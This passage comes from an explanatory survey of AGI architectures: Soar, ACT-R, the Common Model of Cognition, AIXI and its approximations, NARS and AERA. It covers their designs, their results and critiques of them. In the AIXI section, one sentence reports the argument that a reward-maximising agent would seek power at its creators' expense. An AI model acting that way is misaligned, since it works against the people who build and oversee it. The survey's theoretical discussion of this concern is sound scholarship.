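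For this to work, each process must detect that it is stuck and leave its unfinished work in a form that the others can use. The planner that could not accept "70 per cent likely to be a cat" had the same problem. OpenCog addresses part of it by attaching measures of uncertainty to the statements in the shared network, but its designers still have to make very different algorithms interpret those statements consistently.

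Goertzel has argued that much of an architecture's benefit may appear only when all its important processes are in place, so a half-finished system could perform badly even if the design is right. This is possible, since an engine with half its parts doesn't produce half the power. It also makes the design hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on the parts still missing.

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues described a successor, OpenCog Hyperon, which keeps the idea of synergy but replaces most of the software. Programs in its language, MeTTa, are stored in the same network as the system's other knowledge, so a running system can inspect and rewrite them. The designers also want to spread the network over many computers and to include neural networks, including language models. Their account is mainly a design and a work plan, so it offers little evidence that synergy produces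 general ability.

### An attempt at consensus

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's developers, published what became known as the Common Model of Cognition. They abstracted it from Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, an architecture that Rosenbloom had gone on to build. The model divides a human-like mind into five parts:

- perception
- motor control
- working memory
- declarative memory, which holds facts and experiences
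- procedural memory, which holds skills

The parts run in parallel and communicate almost entirely through working memory. Procedural memory supplies one internal action per cycle, and a cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds in a model of a person. As Laird explains, planning, language and reasoning about one's own thoughts have no modules of their own and have to come from long sequences of these cycles. Learning can change what the memories contain, but not the parts or the connections between them.

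The agreement between ACT-R and Soar is limited. The Common Model of Cognition leaves open whether the basic unit of skill is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or a group of rules that propose, compare and carry out an operator, as in Soar. ACT-R has no direct equivalent of Soar's substates, and because its buffers are few and small, it must keep intermediate results in long-term memory. Laird says that nobody can automatically convert a program from one architecture to the other. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines whether language models can help with the translation. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) concerns mathematical checks on models of this kind.

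The three source architectures were also already similar. All of them choose one action at a time based on working memory, whereas Albus's hierarchy has a world model at every level and OpenCog has many algorithms working on one network. The three may have converged because they model the mind accurately, or because their builders shared teachers and assumptions.

### What these systems have done

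In *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred cognitive architectures. They examined 86 that had working implementations, 55 of them still in development, along with more than 700 practical projects. Only a few were pursuing AGI, among them Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and OpenCogPrime, the AGI design for which Goertzel created OpenCog. Most focused very narrowly on one area of application. Kotseruba and colleagues also found that biologically inspired models lacked the range and efficiency of systems based on engineering principles.

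Soar has one of the broadest records of use among cognitive architectures. According to Laird, researchers have used it to control more than 20 real robots, and some agents have run for 30 days without interruption. TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot built in the 1990s, has over 8,000 rules. It and a sister system for helicopters could together fly all the US tactical air missions in simulation, change a mission in mid-flight and communicate in standard military language.

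Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from spoken or written instruction, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including noughts and crosses, sudoku and solitaire. For each, a teacher explains the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie can generalise from a single lesson. It has also learned to deliver objects and patrol a building as a mobile robot.

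ACT-R's successes are mostly of a different kind, because its builders judge a model by how closely it matches people. Researchers have used it to model how children learn the past tense, and to improve teaching software by simulating students. Soar's developers have built some models of people too. Their model of a word-association test, in which the answer to "swiss, cake, cottage" is "cheese", predicted which problems people would find hard with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

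The same fixed machinery has flown simulated aircraft, controlled robots and learned board games. These results count against the view that a general plan has no content until someone designs a new program for each job. Whether the machinery is enough for a general agent depends on where its knowledge came from.

### Hand-built knowledge and limited learning

Programmers wrote TacAir-Soar's rules; the agent did not learn them from experience of flying. Even in the jug puzzle, a programmer has to tell the agent which moves are legal and what each one does. Chunking then makes the agent faster, but doesn't give it any conclusions it couldn't already have worked out. If the large jug leaked, the agent would need a way to notice the leak and correct its predictions before chunking could turn the correction into a useful rule.

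Soar agents can learn from outside information by remembering the effects of past actions and using them to predict future effects, by adjusting their preferences through rewards, or by asking an instructor. Yet Laird says that agents have to be designed with learning in mind, and that the Soar agent Rosie cannot get very far without close human guidance. Rosie cannot form new abstract concepts by itself.

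Laird also graded Soar on fifteen abilities that a human-like agent should have, drawing partly on a list by Newell. Soar passed on eight, including real-time operation and reasoning about the past and future. It partially passed on five, including language and learning from experience, and failed on having a sense of self and on common-sense knowledge. Laird warned that even the passes may be generous, since showing an ability in a few tasks doesn't prove it will extend to every task. After 40 years of work, Laird still felt essential elements were missing, above all an agent's ability to "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some innate knowledge into broad competence.

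In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) found fault with the plans themselves. They imagined an exploration robot that could land on Mars or in the Amazon jungle without special preparation. It would have to decide which sensor readings deserve its limited processing time, meet deadlines set by events around it, learn, and improve its own ways of learning. They compared nine systems, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, against this example and found that all of them lacked important abilities and that many designers had left out attention or real-time operation. Like Thórisson and Nivel, they warned against leaving such functions until later, and thought that adding them to a very large system would probably be impossible.

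Soar's history weakens this argument a little. Long after the original design, its developers added reinforcement learning, separate memories for facts and past episodes, and a system for spatial imagery. These additions worked because each could exchange information with the rest of the system through working memory. Changing a process that everything depends on is harder. Gall and Frühwirth note that adding a module to ACT-R is straightforward, but replacing the way it chooses between rules is not. A complete plan therefore leaves room for more parts, but if the designers are wrong about a transversal function, they may have to rebuild much of the system.

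Researchers disagreed even about whether the plan should stay fixed. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adapted a list of requirements from Laird and Robert Wray that began with a fixed structure for all tasks. They instead required that new tasks need no reprogramming, and they allowed a system to change its own structure dramatically as it developed. They also repeated Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to meet the others.

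### The architects' reply

Laird answers that an agent may lack an ability because it lacks knowledge, not because its architecture is flawed. A person with a healthy brain but no schooling would also fail many tests. Soar agents already handle some language using ordinary rules and memories, without a language module. Laird is less sure about common sense, and says it is an open question whether Soar lacks only the knowledge or also the means to represent and learn it.

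Language models have made this reply easier to test because they contain much of the knowledge that Soar lacks. In *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a Soar agent at the centre of a robot system coordinates the robot's activities, models the situation and learns from the person giving instructions. A language model supplies common-sense knowledge and helps the agent express itself.

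*CogRec* (2025) describes a closer pairing in a system that recommends products or other items to users. When the system's own rules cannot settle a decision, the resulting impasse triggers a query to a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The system can then decide similar cases without another query. This directly addresses the shortage of hand-written rules, but it could also make a plausible mistake by the language model permanent. Chunking is designed to make a rule faithful to the reasoning that produced it, which does not protect against a wrong answer from the language model.

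In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, Laird, Wray and colleagues go further and suggest making a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, one of Soar's own memories. It would learn continuously from the agent's experience, whereas most transformers learn from a large fixed body of data before anyone uses them. If the proposal worked, Soar would gain a form of learning much broader than chunking, but the paper describes a plan and reports no results.

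In all these pairings, the architecture stays in control and the language model supplies knowledge. Other researchers build agents around language models and borrow from the older designs. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) applied concepts from cognitive architectures to such agents, and *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that cognitive models can show designers which processes an agent needs and how these should interact.

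Fan and Lan looked for the old mechanisms in eight software frameworks for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. They found many of them in some form, often because engineers had arrived at them independently. Some agents learn what to keep in memory, and others diagnose their errors and recover from them. Fan and Lan did not find the full combination that Soar has, in which a specific kind of failure opens a protected workspace, the solution returns to the main task, and the system compiles it into a rule that applies only under the right conditions. The result for LIDA was similar. One system had a small workspace with competition and broadcasting, but it did not learn from results what to let in.

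This supports the architects' claim that both the functions and the connections between them matter. It does not show that copying those connections would improve a modern agent, which Fan and Lan offer only as a hypothesis to test. Their ratings are also provisional and come from a single coder.

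## AIXI and NARS, which derive the whole from one principle

The builders of Soar and LIDA started from the functions a mind needs and planned how to connect them. Wang puts AIXI and NARS in a different group of AGI projects, which start from a general principle of rational behaviour and treat functions such as learning and planning as consequences of it. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, describes the best possible agent given unlimited computing power, whereas NARS, Wang's own system, assumes that an agent will always have too little knowledge, time and memory.

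### The AIXI equation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with a control loop. In each cycle the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would not solve AI by itself. It would make perfect chess easy but would not help with driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely, which he intends AIXI to do.

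At step *t*, in the form given by Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, AIXI takes this action:

aₜ = arg max{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here *a* is an action, *o* is an observation and *r* is a reward. The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from the right.

Each *q* is a computer program that could be the agent's environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future. ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves the program's weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of predicting, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. It formalizes Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve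 more trust.

The bracket adds up the rewards from now until *m* steps ahead. The sums to its left average over what the agent might observe, and each "max" picks the best action given what the agent would have observed by then. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The agent takes that action, adds the result to its history and repeats the calculation.

AIXI needs no separate module for curiosity, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward. Suppose an agent has a machine with two buttons and has only ever pressed the left one, which gives 1 point each time. Two programs fit this history. In the first, 10 bits long, the right button gives nothing, and in the second, 12 bits long, it gives 3 points. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent looks one step ahead, the right button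 is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points and the left is worth 1, so it presses left. If it looks ten steps ahead, always pressing left is worth 10 points, while pressing right once and then using the better button is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.2, so it presses right. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many programs.

AIXI's predictions also improve quickly. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof by Hutter to show that the expected total of the squared errors is at most 0.69 × *K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected total is at most 69 however long the agent runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

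Good predictions do not guarantee good decisions. Hutter imagines two worlds in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, action 0 leads to full reward forever and action 1 to none. In the other, the effects are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to guess, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess. No agent can do well in both worlds, so Hutter could not claim that AIXI always eventually does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. He proved a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

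### A score over all environments

The same mathematics gives a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1.

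An environment with *K* = 2 has a weight of 1/4, and one with *K* = 5 has a weight of 1/32. Success in the simpler environment therefore adds eight times as much to an agent's score.

Deep Blue would score badly because chess takes many bits to describe, and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action gave the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. The learner would be hopeless at chess but would score higher overall, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

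An infinite set of environments can't all count equally, so the choice of weights needs justification. Legg and Hutter appeal to how intelligence tests work. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but a tester would mark 58 wrong. If intelligence includes preferring the simpler pattern, a test should on average reward agents that do so.

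*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on the theory, argues that any starting set of weights expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, much as the no-free-lunch results in machine learning rule out a universal learning method. A defender could reply that people also assume simplicity whenever they learn from experience. That would make simplicity a reasonable assumption about our world, but the resulting score would still depend on it.

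The formula measures only what an agent achieves, as do the ten tests that Burnell and colleagues proposed, so a broad enough collection of specialized systems could score as well as a unified design.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

To apply the equation, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the agent's history. Some programs run forever without printing the next observation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish programs that will never finish from those that are just slow. The intelligence measure has the same problem, because computing *K* requires finding the shortest program that works.

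Many quantities that can't be computed exactly can still be approached by better and better guesses. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that, for an agent with an unlimited future and Hutter's original definition of value, no program produces guesses that always settle on AIXI's action. Part of the reason is that when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their value may keep overtaking each other, and the program may switch between them for ever.

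Leike and Hutter got around this by slightly changing the definition of value and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. A program can then approach the right choice, but nobody can tell when it has run long enough, so it is of little use to a robot that must act by a deadline.

Hutter had already proposed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXI*tl* considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. It follows the program for which it can prove the highest reward. (The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself, also relies on proofs.) Each cycle takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* = 100, enough for only about twelve typed characters, a cycle would take more than 10³⁰ × *t* steps.

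### What a small approximation learned

In a 2011 journal article, Veness and colleagues described a version that ran on an ordinary workstation. They replaced both halves of the equation. For prediction, they used only models that estimate the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits, again giving simpler models more weight. For planning, the agent sampled a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and concentrated on the promising ones. A full search would be infeasible even in one of their small mazes, where 4 actions and 16 possible observations allow 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways for the next eight steps to go.

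The agent learned nine small games without being given the rules. In one of them, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and finding the gold earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe would lose 6.5 points on average. If the agent listens twice and hears the tiger behind the same door both times, the chance that the tiger is there rises to about 97 per cent, and opening the other door gains nearly 7 points on average. The agent had to discover all this from its rewards, and came close to the best possible play.

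It came close in seven other games, including noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. The ninth was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the player sees only the nearby walls, whatever is in a direct line of sight, and signs of food close by. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

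These results showed that AIXI could lead to a working program, which had been in doubt. One program learned all nine games, and it matched or beat two rival general learners in the eight smaller ones, on which Veness and colleagues compared them. But it learned slowly, needing half a million steps of experience for noughts and crosses and five million for a poker game with three cards. The researchers also chose its memory length, how far it looked ahead and its rate of exploration separately for each game. They had to add random exploration by hand because the agent could not look far enough ahead to predict the benefits of exploring. The full AIXI equation produces exploration without this addition. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

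Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the universal intelligence score with a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Any such test can use only a finite sample of environments, so it gives up the universality that made the definition attractive.

### A bad programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters little when measuring the complexity of data, because a program that translates between languages adds only a fixed number of bits. In 2003 Hutter thought that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a bad choice of language can ruin AIXI's performance.

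"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" constructs a language that gives a very short program to one strange hypothesis, in which the world behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but the first departure brings zero reward for ever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis starts with ten times the weight of everything else combined, or about 91 per cent. Departing from the routine can then be worth at most about 0.09, so AIXI sticks to any routine that it expects to be worth more than 0.1. Experience never corrects the mistake, because while the agent follows the routine, the strange hypothesis makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary ones and keeps its weight of 91 per cent.

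Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a game of predicting ones and zeros, it could keep AIXI following a routine that gets one in three right, even though random guessing would get half. The bad language is fairly close to a normal one. With the numbers above, a program written for the normal language needs only four extra bits to run in the bad one.

The choice of language also affects the intelligence measure. For any agent that a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some language puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score near the minimum if the test uses one language and the agent another. Pareto optimality turned out to be worthless because every agent has it. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly the choices that agent makes and punishes all others. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which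 depends on the choice of language.

Nobody would pick such a language on purpose, so the practical danger is small, but there is no principled way to say which languages are natural. An earlier attempt ranked them by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking had no stable solution. Exploring more would help an agent escape a dogmatic prior, but the agent would have to take actions it rated as very likely to be disastrous. That may be worse than dogmatism in a world like Hutter's, where one action can determine everything that follows.

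Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, a survey of the field, sees a deeper mistake in rating software alone. Bennett thinks this is pointless because software acts only through a body and hardware that interpret it. For example, the heater from the beginning works in one room but overshoots in a smaller one with the same rule.

### AIXI with learned predictors

Interest in AIXI has revived because neural networks can now approximate its predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) discusses networks trained on data from many randomly generated programs to recognise whichever program is producing the current data. It finds that part of the ideal predictor's guarantee still holds if the network is nearly ideal, but that the network can perform much worse in environments that were rare in training.

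This problem is worse for an agent, because its own plans determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the rarity of an environment and the rarity of a situation in training can multiply the error. Suppose the network falls short of the ideal by 0.001 bits in training, the true environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and the agent's plans take it into some situation ten times as often as training did. The extra prediction error can then be on the order of 0.001 × 1,024 × 10, or about 10. The environment's rarity matters only once the agent's observations start to reveal which environment it is in, because until then training on more common environments covers the same situations. A planner also tends to seek out situations where its model is too optimistic, so a small average error in training is a poor guide to how well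 the agent will choose.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) simplifies the problem with AIQI, which, like AIXI, is a theoretical agent. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow an action over a fixed number of steps, rounded down to one of a limited set of values, and uses these predictions to choose what to do. It does not predict observations in detail.

Two other papers address what Hutter's equation leaves out. AIXI takes its reward as given, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes the argument that such an agent would seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. The paper extends the theory to goals other than reward. AIXI is also separate from its environment. In Hutter's diagram, the two exchange signals but cannot alter each other's workings, so nothing in the environment can damage the agent or slow its thinking.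 *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory for agents that, like the other agents around them, are part of the world they predict.

Researchers now treat AIXI mainly as a limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, describes it as the theoretical endpoint of a scale that runs through human-level AGI and beyond. This use is reasonable as long as readers remember that the endpoint depends on the choice of programming language.

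### NARS and the shortage of everything

Wang thinks AIXI leaves out the main point. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so an agent with unlimited resources would hardly need it. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) sets out what this means for a working system, which has fixed processing speed and storage, works in real time, and must accept new input at any moment. A question may be on any subject, and the answer may be due before the system has searched all its relevant knowledge.

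NARS stands for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. An axiom is a statement that a reasoner accepts permanently, and Wang's principle rules axioms out because the next observation might contradict any of them. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) describes how the system's logic follows from this. The derivation starts with an ideal reasoner that has a complete, finite list of experiences and enough time to work out everything they imply. For this reasoner, a statement is true if it is on the list or follows from it, and otherwise false. A reasoner without the complete list and enough time can only judge how strongly the evidence so far supports a statement.

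NARS records this support as two numbers. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the part in its favour, then

frequency *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence *c* = *w* / (*w* + 1)

Suppose the household robot has looked for the cat in the laundry room four times and found it there three times. For the statement "the cat is in the laundry room", *f* = 3/4 = 0.75 and *c* = 4/5 = 0.8. If the robot finds the cat there on the next six visits, *f* rises to 9/10 = 0.9 and *c* to 10/11, or about 0.91. Finding the cat on 300 of 400 visits would also give a frequency of 0.75, but with a confidence of about 0.998. A single probability of 75 per cent would not distinguish this case from three successes in four visits. Confidence never reaches 1, so no amount of evidence turns a statement into an axiom.

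The two numbers also limit how much weight the system gives its own inferences. A general conclusion from a single example rests on at most one unit of evidence, so its confidence cannot exceed 1/2, though further examples can raise it.

NARS does not start from weights over all possible worlds, so it avoids the dogmatic prior. But it still relies on choices that the principle does not settle, such as the 1 in the confidence formula. If that 1 were a 10, the robot's first four visits would give a confidence of only 0.29. NARS may also differ less from ordinary probability in practice than it appears to. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares three basic rules of NARS with those of PLN, the probabilistic logic used in OpenCog. When the probabilities of the individual terms are highly uncertain, the two systems often give similar results for frequency multiplied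 by confidence.

### One logic for many functions

Wang wants this kind of reasoning to perform the functions that other architectures divide among modules. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a language for programming NARS agents, lists nine levels of the logic. The lowest levels cover what kind of thing something is and what it resembles. Higher levels add sets and relations, then "if … then" statements and variables, and then time, actions and goals. The ninth covers self-monitoring, which *DriftScript* does not address.

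Planning then becomes a form of inference. If the robot has the goal "the cat is out of the drum" and a well-supported belief that lifting the cat achieves this, it can derive lifting the cat as a new goal. If the cat jumps straight back in, the failure counts as evidence against the belief. The robot therefore learns from the outcome of its plan without a separate learning module having to pass the result to a planner, which is the benefit Wang hoped to gain from the unified route.

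### Dividing attention

A system with too little time cannot finish one task before starting the next, so NARS works in short steps. In each step it picks a concept, combines a task with a belief stored in that concept, and puts any conclusions back into memory. Its answer is the best one found so far, and it can replace that answer if it later finds a better one.

*Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) describes the store of concepts, called a "bag". Each item has a priority that the system keeps adjusting, and in Wang's design, items with higher priority are more likely to be selected. Suppose the chances are proportional to priority, and the robot has three tasks: laundry at 0.6, cooking at 0.3 and tidying at 0.1. They receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its steps. When the cat jumps into the drum, a new task enters with a priority of 1.0 and takes half of all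 steps, while the others drop to 30, 15 and 5 per cent. An item's priority fades unless the item proves useful, and when the bag is full, the system removes items with low priority.

Attention is therefore part of every step, as Thórisson and Nivel had demanded. Sharing time in this way also lets the system return to a neglected task later, but it doesn't guarantee success. The robot will probably think about the cat soon, yet it must still work out that the laundry endangers the cat and decide to stop loading. It may also have discarded the one belief it needed. Under Wang's principle, such failures are an acceptable result of limited resources. That is reasonable for a general theory, but worrying in a robot that could hurt the cat.

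### Demonstrations of NARS

Kotseruba and colleagues count NARS among the main efforts to deal with insufficient knowledge and resources in changing environments, and its developers have applied it to several practical problems. The 2021 *Metamodel* paper describes a use of NARS to reason about visual scenes in real time, which it tentatively identifies as the first. In the driver-warning project, the system receives each vehicle's type, position, speed and direction, combines them with background knowledge, such as the weather and other responders' locations, and produces alerts for emergency crews.

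These projects show that the logic can run fast enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence that the logic is enough for a whole mind, because NARS receives "vehicle", "speed" and "direction" as ready-made descriptions, and whoever chose them had already decided which features of the traffic matter.

Language is a similar bottleneck, because NARS accepts statements only in its own notation, Narsese. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents reasoning problems translated from ordinary language, for testing programs that do the translation. The project ran every translation on ONA, a version of NARS built for practical use, and kept only the problems that ONA answered correctly. This makes the collection reliable for testing translators, but the collection can't show how often NARS reasons correctly, because it leaves out the problems that ONA got wrong.

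The logic is also unfinished. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* identifies a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension. The gap is serious because all of the system's actions depend on deriving one goal from another.

Bennett prefers Wang's definition of intelligence to Legg and Hutter's, arguing that an agent that can adapt with limited resources could also reach goals in many environments. This may be true, but Wang's definition doesn't specify how much adaptation counts as general, and it fits many designs besides NARS. If NARS fails at a task, its supporters can blame the confidence formula, the priorities or a lack of experience without questioning the principle. By contrast, Hutter's theory was precise enough that he helped refute its strongest claims.

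## Systems that build their own control structure

NARS can revise any belief it holds, but experience never permanently changes its rules of inference or its way of dividing attention. Wang wrote both in advance, as Soar's developers wrote its decision cycle. Kristinn Thórisson came to think a general controller would be too complex for people to write this way. He thought designers should instead supply a small seed from which the system grows most of its own control structure.

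Thórisson calls the usual method "constructionist", because programmers build AI systems by hand like construction workers, and calls the alternative "constructivist". The argument draws on systems from his own research, including a radio-show host that used special learning modules to learn not to interrupt people or leave awkward pauses. Such modules can't change their inputs and outputs beyond what a programmer provided for, so the host could not have applied the same learning to, say, choosing better questions. Thórisson's group had spent a decade on a method for building larger systems out of modules, and he judged its improvement over standard methods "at best linear".

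That is good evidence that hand-building is slow, though it comes largely from one group. It doesn't show that growing a system is easier. Somebody still has to write the seed, and a mistake in the rules of growth would affect everything that grows from them.

### What AERA starts with

The main attempt to build such a system is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. It is autocatalytic because its parts produce further parts, endogenous because its behaviour comes from its own goals and operation, and reflective because it can inspect what it is doing. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe it in detail in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). They adopt Wang's definition of intelligence, so they expect the system to make its best effort, not to find the best possible action.

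The seed contains a few top-level goals, called drives, and the commands that the system's body can carry out. Sensors cannot detect whether a drive such as "keep operating successfully" is being met, so the programmer adds a model that connects it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. A fixed program, the executive, runs the models and schedules the work. The system must learn nearly all its other models, which could number in the thousands.

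### Models that run in both directions

Each model is a small statement of cause and effect, such as "if the arm lifts the cat, the cat is out of the drum" for the household robot. The robot uses the model to predict the effect when it observes the cause, and to set the cause as a subgoal when the effect is a goal. It then uses other models to break "lift the cat" into smaller subgoals until one of them is a command to the arm. AERA therefore needs no separate planner and can use what it learns about cause and effect to plan immediately.

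The robot predicts and plans at the same time, because a plan based on old predictions would always lag behind events. It can't predict everything, so its current goals determine which predictions are worth making.

Before acting, the robot tries out its subgoals in simulation. Suppose it could save the cat by cutting the power to the whole house. It assumes that it has done so and uses its models to predict that the freezer will thaw. It drops the plan if keeping the food frozen has a higher value than saving the cat, or if it has a better way to save the cat, such as pressing the machine's stop button.

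### Priorities under time limits

AERA divides all this work into small jobs, each of which applies one program, such as a model, to one input. It keeps recalculating which jobs to do first, using the track record of each model and the time left before each deadline:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any input + *U*)

*U* is a small constant. The reliability formula equals frequency times confidence in NARS. A model that has been right eight times out of nine has a reliability of 8/10 = 0.8, and a plan that depends on two such models has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

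The basic value of pursuing a goal is its urgency times its likelihood. Suppose the robot has 5 seconds to get the cat out and 95 seconds to finish loading the laundry, and *U* is 5 seconds. The urgency is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95 for the cat and 1 − 95/100 = 0.05 for the laundry. If the laundry plan has a likelihood of 0.9, rescuing the cat has a value of 0.95 × 0.64 = 0.61, and loading the laundry has a value of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. AERA lowers the value of a goal that it predicts will be achieved anyway, so the value of the rescue would fall if the robot saw the cat jumping out.

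A job's priority also depends on how useful its model is to the rest of the system. If a model has produced a valuable goal, the system runs its predictions early, and if a model's predictions matter, the system uses it to produce subgoals early. When the robot is overloaded, low-value jobs wait until their deadlines pass and are then dropped. When it has time to spare, it can follow up less promising ideas.

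Urgency and likelihood don't measure how important a goal is, so a trivial goal due now can outrank an important one due tomorrow, unless the programmer has ranked the drives behind them differently.

This scheduling is AERA's attention. It is a transversal function rather than a module because it applies in the same way to learning, planning and prediction. Helgi Páll Helgason (the Helgasson of the 2012 comparison of nine architectures) wrote a doctoral thesis on a general attention mechanism and published a design for one with Nivel and Thórisson. According to the abstract in Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*, they argued that many AGI designs wrongly assume unlimited resources. Thórisson and Helgasson use their exploration robot to explain that directing attention well requires expectations about what will happen next, which in turn require prediction. AERA's design follows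 this reasoning closely.

### Learning from surprises

AERA builds new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal without predicting it. Suppose the robot wants a drum to stop, and the drum stops unexpectedly. Just before that, the owner said "stop", a lamp flickered and the cat miaowed. The robot sets aside any events its models already explain and makes a candidate model from each of the rest, assuming that an earlier event may be the cause. Nivel and colleagues admit that this is closer to guessing than to proving.

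The system tests its guesses against later events. A model that has been right once has a reliability of 1/2. If the lamp flickers again and the drum keeps turning, the lamp model's reliability drops to 1/3, and after another failure to 1/4. If a model's reliability falls below one threshold, the system stops using its predictions but keeps checking them so the model can recover. It deletes the model if reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

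A long record of success could keep a model in use after it has stopped working. A model with 900 successes in 1,000 predictions would have to fail 800 times in a row before its reliability fell to one half. AERA therefore scales the record down to a fixed number of cases when it decides whether to switch a model off. If the record counted as nine successes in ten, eight failures in a row would be enough.

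The system also has to learn when a model applies. Nivel and colleagues give the example of finding a bus to Reykjavik University. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, but a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not. After the second success, the system replaces the plate with a variable, giving the rule that any yellow 19 goes there. After the second failure, it forms a rule that yellow buses don't go to the university, with an exception for the 19. Eventually it stops checking plates when looking for a bus. It has then learned what to pay attention to, which the programmer of an ordinary controller decides in advance.

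This method can wrongly identify an earlier event as the cause of a later one. The equations in AERA's models must also be linear, so the system has to approximate more complicated relationships by applying linear equations repeatedly.

### Learning to give an interview

The AERA team tested the design on an agent called S1, which watched two people hold mock television interviews and then replaced one of them. The people saw each other as animated figures across a virtual table. S1 received their movements, their words from a speech recogniser, and the tone and timing of their speech. The accompanying table combines the 2013 report with a shorter account in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2014).

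| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The interviewer tells the other person to move blocks and balls | The interviewer asks about recycling six objects |
| Language | About a dozen words, spoken only by the interviewer | 100 words, spoken by both people |
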